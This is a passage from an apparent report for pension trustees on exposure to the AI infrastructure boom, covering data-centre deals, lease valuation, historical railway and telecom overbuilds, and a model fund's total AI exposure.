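The purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which closed on 21 July 2026, is among the largest private deals in the industry. According to Aligned Data Centers (2026), the deal valued the company at about $40 billion including debt. The company has 51 campuses in North and South America, with over 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, some of it only planned. The buyers were MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, and they committed another $5 billion for expansion. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025) lists the partnership's founders as BlackRock, GIP, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Parameter names Kuwait's sovereign fund and Singapore's Temasek among its backers.

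The sellers were infrastructure funds run by Macquarie and their co-investors. Macquarie first invested in Aligned in 2018. The price came from outside buyers, so it is better evidence of value than an appraisal. But Nvidia sells chips to data centres and Microsoft rents space in them, so both have reasons beyond rental income to want more data centres. A pension fund with money in a GIP fund may now own part of Aligned, and its trustees should ask whether it does.

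The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (CPP Investments) manages C$793.3 billion and has invested in data centres since 2017, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CPP Investments Ramps Up Data Center Investments*. Its recent deals cover most of the routes:

| Deal | Date | CPP's commitment | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ares fund, Japan | June 2025 | C$1.7 billion | Share of a fund building three campuses near Tokyo |
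| Cambridge, Ontario | July 2025 | C$225 million | Half of a construction loan |
| atNorth, Nordic countries | February 2026 | US$1.6 billion (about C$2.2 billion) | About 60% of the company |
| CtrlS, India | June 2026 | Up to C$1 billion | 8.2% of the company and a share of a joint venture |
| EQT's AI strategy | July 2026 | C$2.4 billion | Investment in a strategy led by EdgeConneX |

These commitments total about C$7.5 billion, just under 1% of the fund. The table leaves out a partnership with the developer Goodman, in which the two are together investing A$3.9 billion in projects in Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris. It also omits older deals, including a 2024 stake in Australia's AirTrunk mentioned in *CPP Investments puts $2.4B into EQT's AI infrastructure buildout* (Hemmadi, 2026). The original announcements are worth checking when compiling such a list. For example, *Chief Investment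 Officer* puts the CtrlS deal at C$1.4 billion, apparently because it mistook the C$1 billion total for the price of the 8.2% stake, which CPP Investments (2026) gives as C$588 million.

The atNorth deal shows how much debt can come with an owner's stake. Equinix (2026), the data-centre company that is buying the other 40%, values atNorth at $4 billion and puts the loans for the purchase and later expansion at $4.2 billion. If $1.6 billion buys 60%, the owners are putting in about $2.7 billion in total, so roughly $1.3 billion of the loans would pay for the purchase and $2.9 billion for expansion. Debt would rise from a third of total funding at the start to about 61% once atNorth has drawn all the loans.

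In October 2024, AustralianSuper, which managed A$342 billion, agreed to invest A$2.2 billion in DataBank, an American operator with more than 65 data centres. AustralianSuper (2024) says the money would finance DataBank's growth, so it went to the company rather than to a selling shareholder. DataBank serves many businesses from many sites, so it depends less on one tenant than a hyperscaler campus does. DigitalBridge was already an investor in DataBank. A year earlier, AustralianSuper had agreed to pay A$2.5 billion for a minority stake in Vantage's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also through DigitalBridge. Together, the two investments equalled 1.4% of the fund.

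Aware Super has over A$6 billion of its A$210 billion in digital infrastructure, or about 3%, though that category can also include phone towers and fibre. At LACERA, AI-related real assets were about 0.4% of the fund. Applying these percentages to the model fund gives a rough estimate of $40 million to $300 million in data centres. The top of that range is less than a quarter of the model fund's $1.35 billion of AI exposure through listed shares.

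### Sovereign funds' stakes in AI developers

Some state investors have bought stakes in companies that develop AI models as well as in data centres. MGX, which the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 launched in 2024, owns part of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the first day's closing price. MGX has also raised $49 billion from investors for its first fund.

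Owning stakes in three rival developers protects MGX if one takes customers from another, but offers little protection if customers pay less for AI than all three expect. In that case, Aligned's tenants might also need less data-centre space.

Qatar's sovereign fund, which manages more than $580 billion, invested in three successive Anthropic funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Zawya. Two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, took part in the $65 billion round in May, which GIC co-led (GIC, 2026). EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds and that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

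That implies about 180 million shares, so the rebound in Anthropic's price between 25 November and 3 December added about $7 billion to GIC's stake. Before the listing, its value changed only when a new funding round set a price, which made the investment look steadier than it was.

Pension funds more often own such stakes through venture capital funds, where an old investment can be worth far more than it cost. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that Spark Capital invested $75 million in Anthropic in 2023 for a stake worth $7 billion by October 2026. A pension fund with a 2% share of that investment would have paid $1.5 million for a holding worth $140 million, before the manager's cut. Trustees should therefore ask for current values and check that their analysts count a newly listed company only once, under either private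 equity or listed shares.

### What to read in a data-centre investment

An assessment of a data-centre investment should start with the tenant, because the value of a long lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay the rent. The building behind CPP's loan in Ontario is fully leased to a long-term tenant, but Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP Investments commits $225 million to AI-leased data centre project* describes that tenant as a cloud provider focused on AI chips. Such a company relies on its own customers, so a lender or owner should find out who they are and whether a stronger parent company guarantees the rent. At the top end of the market, a few tenants recur. Fortune (2026) reports Moody's finding that five hyperscalers had promised $969 billion in future lease payments at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not begun. A pension fund may hold Microsoft's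 shares, its bonds and a building that Microsoft rents, all of which are exposed to Microsoft's fortunes.

Next, a trustee should compare when the lease ends with when the loan falls due. If the loan falls due after the lease ends, the lender is relying on the owners to find another tenant. If it falls due earlier, the owners may have to refinance at a higher interest rate while the rent stays the same. The loan is safest when the rent repays most of it before the tenant can leave. The maximum length of a lease can mislead. Meta's lease on Hyperion, for example, could last 20 years but commits the company to only four at a time.

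Exit rights need careful reading even when the first term of a lease is long. A tenant may be able to cancel if the site opens late, or to hand back part of the space. A renewal option at a fixed rent also favours the tenant, who will renew if market rents have risen and bargain or leave if they have fallen.

A site cannot open on time without power, so investors should distinguish a signed grid connection with a date from an application for one. CPP Investments says its four projects with Goodman have secured power connections and planning permits, which removes two common causes of delay. Permits can fail late in the process. *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus* (Uko, 2026) describes how QTS gave up a 2,100-acre project in Virginia after years of lawsuits, over a technical fault in a newspaper notice.

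Finally, investors should check who owns the chips. A tenant who brings its own bears the cost when they become obsolete. If the data centre's owners instead buy $300 million of chips and spread the cost over six years, as Alphabet does with its servers, the accounts will still value the chips at $100 million after four years. If the tenant leaves then, a new one may want a newer model. The building can become outdated too, because newer chips draw more power and often need liquid cooling, which an older hall may be unable to supply without expensive work.

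### A building at renewal

Investors value a rented building by dividing its annual rent by the yield that buyers require:

value = annual rent ÷ required yield

A data centre that earns $55 million a year is worth $1 billion at a yield of 5.5%. Suppose the owners put in $400 million and borrowed $600 million. When the lease ends, the tenant agrees to stay only if the rent falls by 30%, to $38.5 million, and buyers now want a yield of 7%. The building is then worth $550 million. The owners have lost their $400 million, and a sale would leave the lenders $50 million short.

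Neither change alone would have done this. With the lower rent and the old yield, the building would be worth $700 million, leaving the owners $100 million. With the old rent and the higher yield, it would be worth about $786 million, leaving them about $186 million.

At an interest rate of 6%, the loan costs $36 million a year, slightly less than the new rent, so the building may still cover its costs. But when the loan falls due, a new lender willing to advance 60% of the building's value would provide only $330 million. The owners would have to find another $270 million or hand the building over.

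The outcome changes if the rent has been repaying the loan. The table shows the results if all the rent went to the lenders, who charged 6% interest, the tenant paid all running costs, and the building is worth $550 million when the first lease ends.

| Length of first lease | Loan still owed | Owners' remaining stake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $517 million | $33 million |
| 10 years | $350 million | $200 million |
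| 15 years | $158 million | $392 million |

With a 15-year lease, the owners nearly recover their $400 million but receive no income in the meantime. If they had taken the spare rent as income each year, the whole $600 million would still be outstanding and the cut in rent would wipe out their stake.

A long lease doesn't protect the appraised value, however. Suppose the old rent has five years left to run, and buyers already expect the lower rent after that and want a 7% return. The five years of rent are worth about $226 million today and the building's later value about $392 million, for a total of $618 million. An appraiser who still uses the old annual rent of $55 million and a 5.5% yield will report $1 billion. Trustees should therefore ask what rent and yield each valuation uses, and when the lease ends.

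### The owners' case and the record of 2025 and 2026

Owners argue that a data centre resembles a toll road or a power line more than a technology company. Universal Asset Owners' *AI Data Center Investing for Institutional Allocators* gives three reasons: hyperscalers sign leases of 10 to 20 years, the rent usually rises with inflation, and few competitors can secure enough power to build nearby. Scarce power is probably the strongest of these, because a tenant who leaves a connected site may wait years for another. In December 2026, Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* found that access to power and customer commitments were still shaping new deals.

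*Pension funds among investors fearing AI bubble in software firms*, an article in European Pensions, reports a survey of professional investors by the fund manager Robocap. In it, 84% saw a potential bubble in AI software and only 29% saw one in data centres, yet 99% thought companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure. If they are right about the spending, some data centres will be hard to let at today's rents.

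In March 2025, Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reported that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects totalling 2 gigawatts in six months. The TD Cowen analysts who found this blamed an oversupply relative to Microsoft's demand forecast and the company's decision not to support extra training work for OpenAI. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reported that Microsoft had also deferred and cancelled some existing leases.

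Demand across the industry held up after Microsoft's cancellations, and Microsoft now has more customers than it can serve. TD Cowen judged the effect on outside landlords as a group to be neutral because OpenAI was moving its work to other partners, according to Fortune (2025). But the tenants changed. TechRadar's *Microsoft skirts around rumors that it has cancelled several data center projects* reports that Microsoft passed up a $12 billion option on capacity at the cloud company CoreWeave and OpenAI took it. An owner who exchanges Microsoft for OpenAI collects the same rent from a financially much weaker tenant.

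TipRanks reports that TD Cowen tied a number of Microsoft's lease cancellations to landlords' delays with power and equipment. The owner of an unfinished site can therefore lose a lease when power is scarce, even though scarcity protects the owner of a finished one. Funds that finance construction carry more of this risk than funds that buy buildings already in use.

In 2026 the difficulties have mostly affected planned sites. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan*, reports that the developer Crusoe stopped work on a Wyoming project after failing to win customers, including Google. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts cancelled or delayed American projects at $130 billion in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, disputes claims that half of the year's data centres are late or cancelled.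 Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that they and others rent. Both accounts can be true, because SemiAnalysis forecast only capacity due by December, and many of the projects in the $130 billion were probably years from opening.

This evidence concerns whether sites get built and find a first tenant. Owners' returns also depend on tenants renewing, and few of the leases signed since the AI boom began will expire before the 2030s. Meta's first chance to leave Hyperion, for example, comes in 2033. Until leases come up for renewal, a trustee can ask each manager to value its buildings assuming a 30% lower rent at renewal and a 7% yield, and to report how much of the owners' money would be left.

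## What the railway and telecom overbuilds did to investors

Assumptions such as a 40% fall in AI shares or a 30% cut in a data centre's rent need evidence. The best evidence comes from earlier overbuilds, when companies built more capacity than customers would pay for at prices that covered its cost. Good records of Britain's railways in the 1840s, American railways in the 1870s and 1890s, and telecom networks around 2000 show how far prices fell, how long recovery took, who bore the loss and what the assets later earned.

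### Britain's Railway Mania

Between 1843 and 1845 British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies, a boom that historians call the Railway Mania. Construction followed, and *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2011) cites estimates that railways absorbed 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko finds that almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

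Most of the new companies sold partly paid shares. A buyer paid about a tenth of the price up front and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed money for construction. A buyer who had paid £2 towards a £20 share doubled their money if the value of the full share rose to £22, and lost the £2 if it fell to £18. Campbell finds that people who subscribed to new railways in 1845 beat the market by an average of 107% on the first day of trading. If they had paid in full at the start, they would have gained about 7%. By the end of that year 186 new companies had listed, and their shareholders had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised.

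Railways made most of these calls between 1846 and 1848, when share prices were already falling. Shareholders who lacked the cash sold the shares being called, or sold others to pay. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of a call. Over five weeks the gap was 4.7%, so about half the fall came from temporary selling pressure. Some holders stopped paying and lost their shares. On one early line, the Cheltenham and Great Western, investors had forfeited almost a quarter of the shares by 1843.

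*The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) points out that a pension fund's commitment to a private fund works in much the same way. Capital calls may also arrive after market sentiment has changed.

Railway share prices fell far but slowly. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that the railway index fell 66% from its peak on 8 August 1845 to its low on 19 April 1850, with only 18 percentage points of that fall in the first four months. Returns depended heavily on when an investor bought. Someone who bought Great Western Railway shares in February 1845 had lost 39% three years later, even counting dividends, while someone who had bought in February 1843 was still 10% ahead.

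Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames bad forecasts more than fraud. Promoters said that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year before running expenses, or 10% of its cost. The new lines actually cost 50% to 100% more, and most took in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. At the midpoints of these ranges, annual revenue was 3.6% of cost. The older, profitable railways suffered too, because they had built branches and bought new lines.

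By Odlyzko's figures, the whole industry's revenue minus running costs in 1845 was 5.48% of all the capital invested in it. That return fell to 3.31% in 1850, then rose to 4.37% in 1865 and 4.83% in 1872, so 27 years after the peak the railways still earned less on each pound than they had in 1845. Another building boom in the 1860s caused some of the later weakness. The main lines kept paying dividends, but smaller ones. Ordinary shareholders in the East Anglian Railway, one of the worst cases, were still waiting for a dividend in 1855.

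Lenders largely escaped losses, as did most owners of preference shares, who receive dividends before ordinary shareholders. Parliament generally limited a railway's loans to a quarter of its capital, so there was plenty of shareholders' money to absorb losses, and very few railways went bankrupt.

### Whether investors should have known

Odlyzko and the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner disagree about how to interpret this record. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that investors ignored trustworthy figures showing that demand would not support so many railways. In a separate study of share prices, Campbell concludes that there was no bubble. He finds that differences in dividends, growth and risk explain the differences in share prices in every week he examined, and that railways were priced no differently from other companies.

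*Bubbles and Leverage* estimates that the new railways needed to pay dividends of at least 5.3% of the money invested to match other shares. Established railways were paying up to 7.2%, and the prospectuses of new ones promised an average of 7.9%. Campbell's case rests partly on these figures, which could have led a buyer in 1845 to think the shares modestly priced.

Campbell and Turner also used the subscriber lists that Parliament printed to identify the buyers. Women and clergymen, often portrayed as the typical victims, provided 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7%. The largest 4% of subscribers provided half. Many subscribers had invested before, and at least 30.6% of the Scottish ones also owned bank shares. The lists don't include people who later bought shares from subscribers at higher prices. The Great Western's records are more useful for that, and show that women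 and inexperienced investors were more likely to have bought late and lost money, while merchants were more likely to have sold in time.

Campbell and Turner make it hard to blame the Mania on naive investors such as widows. But experienced investors can share a mistaken forecast, and Campbell's price test compares shares with one another, so it cannot detect an error that affected all of them. Railways did pay the 7.2% dividend, but they earned it on a small network and then tripled its mileage. Odlyzko explains the losses better, although his evidence is stronger on how wrong the forecasts were than on how obvious the error was in 1845. The argument that AI shares are reasonably priced because the hyperscalers earn so much raises a similar question, since today's profits come from data centres already built and are weaker evidence of what several times as many will earn.

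### American railways and their bondholders

American railways borrowed far more. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. Railway building peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s.

The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million. He then lent the railway money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw at any time, and the bank failed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Within two years a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

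The defaults went on for years. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012), which uses American default records going back to 1866, found that more than half of all corporate bonds defaulted between 1871 and 1879, most of them issued by railways, and more than a quarter between 1891 and 1896. In the worst year in those records, 16.25% of bonds defaulted, compared with 6.73% in the worst year of the Great Depression.

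Bondholders still recover something after a default, because they have a claim on the railway. After the failures of 1893, seven large systems, including the Union Pacific, the Erie and the Northern Pacific, reorganised by exchanging old securities for new ones that paid less interest and asking many shareholders for cash. The table compares the market value of the old securities a year before failure with that of the new ones a year after reorganisation. An income bond pays interest only when the railway earns it.

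| Security | Change in value |
|---|---|
| Branch-line bonds | +14% |
| General mortgage bonds | −7% |
| Junior mortgage bonds | −54% |
| Income bonds | −31% |
| Preferred shares | −62% |
| Common shares | −21%, before counting the cash that shareholders paid in |

Together, these securities fell in value from $654 million to $548 million, or 16%, while comparable railway bonds and shares fell by about 4%. By December 1906 they were worth $1.2 billion. Investors who could keep their securities for 14 years and pay the extra cash did well. Those who had to sell in 1897 took the loss, and holders of junior claims took most of it. A pension fund that lends to a data centre should likewise find out how many other lenders are paid before it.

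Railways were only part of the trouble in these years, since banks failed too. Giesecke and colleagues find that bond defaults alone had no significant effect on American output, whereas banking crises did lasting damage. In Harford's *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), the economic historian William Quinn makes the same point about Britain in the 1840s, when banks mostly stayed out of the railway boom and the damage was limited. But The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* links the railway crash of the 1870s to the longest slump in American history.

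### Telecom and internet shares, 1996 to 2003

A 1996 law opened the American telephone market to new competitors just as the internet was spreading. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman showed in 1998 that it had since been doubling about once a year.

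Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than 300,000-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold if it doubles once a year. Companies that believed the faster rate had good reason to lay as much fibre-optic cable as they could finance. They also put many spare strands in each trench, because digging costs far more than glass. Engineers then found ways to send more data down each strand. By 2001 the price of capacity had collapsed, and most estimates suggested that less than 5% of the fibre in American long-distance networks was carrying any traffic.

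Much of the money was borrowed, and some of it came from the companies that sold the equipment. Lucent, which made telephone switches and fibre gear, agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar, a young network company, up to $2 billion to buy Lucent's products. Lucent's sales rose, but it had no real income from those sales until Winstar repaid. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent's shares, which had been among the most widely held in the United States, fell from about $84 at the end of 1999 to less than $1 in October 2002. Nvidia's guarantee for a customer's campus in Ohio resembles this kind of lending.

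Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company owned by the state investor Temasek later paid $250 million for 61.5% of it. WorldCom, which had hidden its falling profits with one of the largest accounting frauds in history, followed in July 2002 with what was then the biggest American bankruptcy on record. Its shareholders got nothing, and most of its bondholders got about 36 cents on the dollar.

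The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% from its close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to its close of 1,114 on 9 October 2002. It did not close above its old peak until April 2015. Many companies in it had vanished by then, and some survivors took longer to recover. Cisco, whose equipment ran much of the internet, stayed profitable for nearly all of that time, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 closing high until December 2025.

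The fibre proved useful, just as the railways had. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes Odlyzko as saying that hardly any of the railway lines of the 1840s went unused. But a useful asset may enrich its customers more than its owners. EconoFact describes the dot-com bust as one of profitability, in which investors could not capture enough of the economic gains to justify their spending. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Buyers like the Singaporean company could pay a fraction of what the network had cost and earn a return on that lower price.

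### What happened to pensions

Pension plans in the United States and Britain had surpluses before the crash and large deficits after it, because share prices fell while lower interest rates raised the value of the pensions they owed. The table shows a hypothetical company plan with 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds. The bonds have a duration of 5 and the plan's liabilities have a duration of 12.

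| Change | Assets | Liabilities | Funded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $110.0 million | $100 million | 110% |
| Shares fall 40% | $83.6 million | $100 million | 84% |
| Interest rates fall by one percentage point | $112.2 million | $112 million | 100% |
| Both | $85.8 million | $112 million | 77% |

The bonds gain when rates fall, but by far less than the liabilities, because the plan holds fewer bonds than liabilities and the bonds have shorter terms. Something like this happened to the plans of companies in the S&P 500, which went from a combined surplus of about $280 billion at the end of 1999 to a deficit of about $220 billion three years later. British companies' plans went through the same reversal, and the FTSE 100 index of large British companies fell by 53% between December 1999 and March 2003. Longer lives and a 1997 change in how dividends were taxed also contributed to British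 deficits. Many employers responded by closing their defined benefit plans to new staff.

The pension surpluses of the 1990s might have absorbed more of the losses if many employers had not taken contribution holidays, paying little or nothing into their plans while markets were rising. Tax rules encouraged this. A British law of 1986 penalised plans whose assets exceeded their liabilities by more than 5%, and American rules limited the tax relief on contributions to plans that were already well funded.

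Public employers did much the same. In 1999 California raised pensions for state workers after CalPERS projected that investment returns would keep the cost down. The state paid CalPERS about $160 million in the 2000–01 fiscal year and more than $2 billion in 2003–04. Taxpayers had to cover the increase while the same crash was reducing the state's tax revenue. US public plans as a group were roughly fully funded in 2000 and have not been since.

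The crash also strained the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal agency that insures company pensions in the United States. It went from a surplus of $9.7 billion in September 2000 to a deficit of $11.2 billion three years later. Its largest new burden was Bethlehem Steel, whose plan it took over in December 2002 with a shortfall of more than $3 billion. Steelmakers had been in trouble for years, and their pension plans, like those of other companies, held shares. The PBGC caps the pensions it pays, so some steelworkers lost part of what their employer had promised. Britain had no such insurer until 2005, and before then some workers at bankrupt companies lost most of their pensions.

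Losses on individual companies were much smaller than the overall fall in pension assets. CalPERS lost about $565 million on WorldCom, only about 2% of the nearly $30 billion by which its total assets shrank between June 2000 and June 2002. New York State's main pension fund lost more than $300 million on WorldCom, then led a lawsuit that recovered over $6 billion for all investors from the company's banks and others. A trustee who asks only which AI company might become the next WorldCom would overlook the larger risk of a broad fall in the fund's assets.

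Workers who held much of their savings in one company's shares faced a larger risk. Enron, an energy trader that had also built a fibre network, made its 401(k) contributions in its own shares, and most workers could not sell those before they were 50. At the end of 2000, Enron shares made up about 62% of the plan's assets. The price fell from over $80 to less than $1 within a year, so the average saver lost over 60% of their account, and often their job too. A 2006 law now lets workers sell such shares after three years of service. The risk remains for anyone at a chipmaker or hyperscaler who receives shares as pay and also owns them through an index fund.

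### Figures for a loss scenario

| What fell | Fall | Peak to low | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway shares, from 1845 | 66% | 4 years 8 months | Earnings on capital still lower after 27 years |
| Securities of seven failed US railways, from 1892 | 16% | About 5 years, to the date measured | Less than 14 years |
| FTSE 100, from 1999 | 53% | 3 years 2 months | 15 years |
| Nasdaq Composite, from 2000 | 78% | 2 years 7 months | 15 years |
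| S&P 500, from 2000 | 49% | 2 years 6 months | 7 years, then lost again until 2013 |

The table leaves out dividends, which would shorten the recoveries, and inflation, which would lengthen them. Judged against these figures, a 40% fall in AI shares looks like a fairly mild test. The S&P 500 fell by more than 40%, even though about two-thirds of the index was outside technology. A 50% fall is a reasonable central case for a bust, and an 80% fall is a severe case that has happened before. A recovery could take longer than a 60-year-old worker has left before retirement.

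These figures describe what happens in a bust and do not forecast one. Historians naturally write more about disasters. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes the British railway boom of the 1830s as giant, wildly speculative and profitable for investors. Share prices fell along the way, and the gains went to investors who held on.

### How the AI boom differs

The hyperscalers are much richer than the companies that built railways or undersea cables, and most have modest debts. That protects their lenders and makes bankruptcies like WorldCom's less likely among the largest companies. But the British railways also had modest debts, and their ordinary shareholders still lost two-thirds of their money. The model fund has far more money in AI shares than in loans to AI borrowers, so this protection covers the smaller part of its exposure. Ahamed thinks the protection is weakening,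 because each company fears falling behind and borrows to keep up. He puts AI spending at 2% to 3% of American GDP, close to the 2.5% that railways averaged in the 1870s and 1880s.

AI companies also have more customers than most earlier builders did at this stage. The journalist Derek Thompson reported in March 2026 that spending and revenue were both growing at historic rates, and he became less confident that AI was a bubble. Fast-growing revenue should make a loss smaller, but it is not enough on its own to protect investors. Odlyzko's figures imply that the total revenue of British railways rose by more than half between 1845 and 1850, from about £8.8 million to £13.8 million, while share prices fell by two-thirds. Mileage grew even faster than revenue, so revenue per mile fell by 40%. Trustees should therefore compare AI revenue with the money invested to earn it. IEEE ComSoc's *Big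 tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry will need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030, which is more than the combined 2024 revenue of six of the largest technology companies.

Late demand would cause larger losses on chips than on fibre because chips have shorter useful lives. Glass fibre can last 25 years, so a three-year wait for customers wastes about 12% of its life. Analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc expect most AI processors to be useful for three to five years, so the same wait would waste at least 60% of theirs. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. A glut of chips would clear sooner than the glut of fibre did, which would help the owners of those buildings if they could survive a few lean years.

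Passive ownership spreads losses more widely. In 1845 people had to choose to subscribe to a railway, and those who refused lost little, whereas a saver in a default fund today automatically owns the companies building AI infrastructure. Such a saver is unlikely to be ruined the way an Enron worker was, but far more people would lose something. Diversification may also help less than it did in 2000, when the Nasdaq fell by 39% but American value shares, which are cheap relative to profits or assets, rose. AI infrastructure companies now make up about 40% of the S&P 500, so an index fund has less money in other companies to cushion a fall.

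Private finance probably makes the loss larger and certainly makes it harder to see. Some off-balance-sheet ventures, unlike Hyperion, borrow to buy the chips too, according to Michigan Public (2025). Holders of that debt could end up like the junior bondholders of the 1890s, with collateral that loses value every year. Capital calls could also force investors to sell, as they did in the 1840s. By Quinn's argument, the wider economy should suffer less if the losses fall on long-term investors rather than banks. But those investors include pension funds and insurers, so savers could lose more.

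Retirement systems have also changed since 2000. Many American and British company plans have moved from shares into bonds that match their liabilities, so a crash would probably hurt them less than it did then. US public plans have less protection because they are about 85% funded, compared with roughly 100% in 2000. Much more retirement money is now in individual accounts, which the PBGC does not insure.

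## Adding up the exposure and testing it against a fall

To find out how much they could lose, the model fund's trustees need to add up its AI exposure using one scope, then test the whole fund against a fall. Benham and MacLellan estimate the AI share of most asset classes under the moderate scope, which covers power and data-centre companies as well as chipmakers and hyperscalers. For private credit, the table uses 11%, the midpoint of the range that LACERA's staff found in their fund's credit holdings.

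### The total

AI exposure = the sum, over all asset classes, of value × AI share

| Asset class | Value | AI share | AI exposure | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shares | $4,500 million | 37% | $1,665 million | one estimate only |
| Bonds | $2,500 million | 3% | $75 million | $50–100 million |
| Private equity | $1,000 million | 17.5% | $175 million | $100–250 million |
| Infrastructure | $800 million | 20% | $160 million | $80–240 million |
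| Real estate | $700 million | 10% | $70 million | one estimate only |
| Private credit | $500 million | 11% | $55 million | $25–85 million |
| Total | $10,000 million | 22% | $2,200 million | $1,990–2,410 million |

The model fund therefore has about 22% of its assets exposed to AI, with a range of about 20% to 24%. Listed shares make up three-quarters of that exposure, so a board that looked only at them would find 16.7%. Benham and MacLellan think most of the benefit of the exercise may come from learning that the total is meaningfully larger.

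The range is too narrow, because it does not allow for error in the 37% for shares. That figure dates from April and uses a broader scope than the earlier 30% estimate from index weights. With 30%, the total would be $1.89 billion, or 18.9%. Some of the other inputs are also rough. The 10% for real estate comes from indexes of listed property companies, and a fund that owns only flats and offices might have no data centres. LACERA's criteria for AI exposure were wider than the moderate scope, but doubling the private credit figure would add only half a percentage point to the total.

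### One company in several asset classes

The total doesn't show how much of the exposure depends on the same few companies. 赵 gives Alphabet as an example, with a market value of $4 trillion, $130 billion of debt and infrastructure linked to more than 30 data centres. Suppose Alphabet makes up 4% of the model fund's shares, and the fund's other managers hold these amounts:

| What the fund owns | What Alphabet is | Amount |
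|---|---|---|
| Shares in the global index | The company owned | $180 million |
| Bonds | The borrower | $20 million |
| Stakes in data centres | The landlord's tenant | $30 million |
| Loans to data-centre developers | The tenant whose rent repays the loan | $10 million |
| Total | | $240 million |

The fund has 2.4% of its assets in investments that depend on Alphabet, including 1.8% in Alphabet shares. If its board allowed at most 2% in any one company and checked only the shares, it would find no problem. These investments wouldn't lose value equally, since Alphabet would keep paying its rent and interest long after its share price had halved. But all four would lose value if news made lenders doubt Alphabet's ability to repay its debts.

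Amazon, Meta and Oracle have also borrowed heavily in 2026, so the fund is likely to hold their bonds as well as their shares. The table lists further links.

| Company | Links to the fund's holdings besides shares and bonds |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Rents data centres, owns part of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Rents data centres, owns part of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Rents data centres, owns part of OpenAI, helped found the partnership that bought Aligned |
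| Meta | Rents Hyperion and guarantees its value |
| Oracle | Rents data centres to supply OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Invests in AI developers, guarantees a campus in Ohio |

A trustee can list the final payers by asking each manager to name them for its five largest AI holdings. For a building, the final payer is the tenant, and for a power plant it is the customer with the long-term contract.

### AI companies that finance one another

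These companies also depend on each other. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. Some of the money Nvidia and Microsoft invest could come back to them as sales, which analysts call circular financing.

Suppose a chipmaker buys a $10 billion stake in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion. If investors value the chipmaker at ten times its yearly sales and expect the orders to continue, its market value could rise by $100 billion. If the developer then can't find enough paying customers, the chipmaker loses both the orders and the value of its stake. A pension fund that owned the chipmaker through an index fund and the developer through a venture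 fund would lose on both.

Van der Jagt warns that technology companies increasingly rely on each other's spending in this way, so a setback at one can spread quickly. Such deals can still reflect real demand. Suppliers have long financed their customers, and a developer with fast-growing sales may need chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. The arrangement fails when the customer depends on its suppliers' money, as Winstar did on Lucent's. Circular financing adds nothing to the model fund's $2.2 billion, but it makes the different parts more likely to fall together.

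### The total portfolio approach

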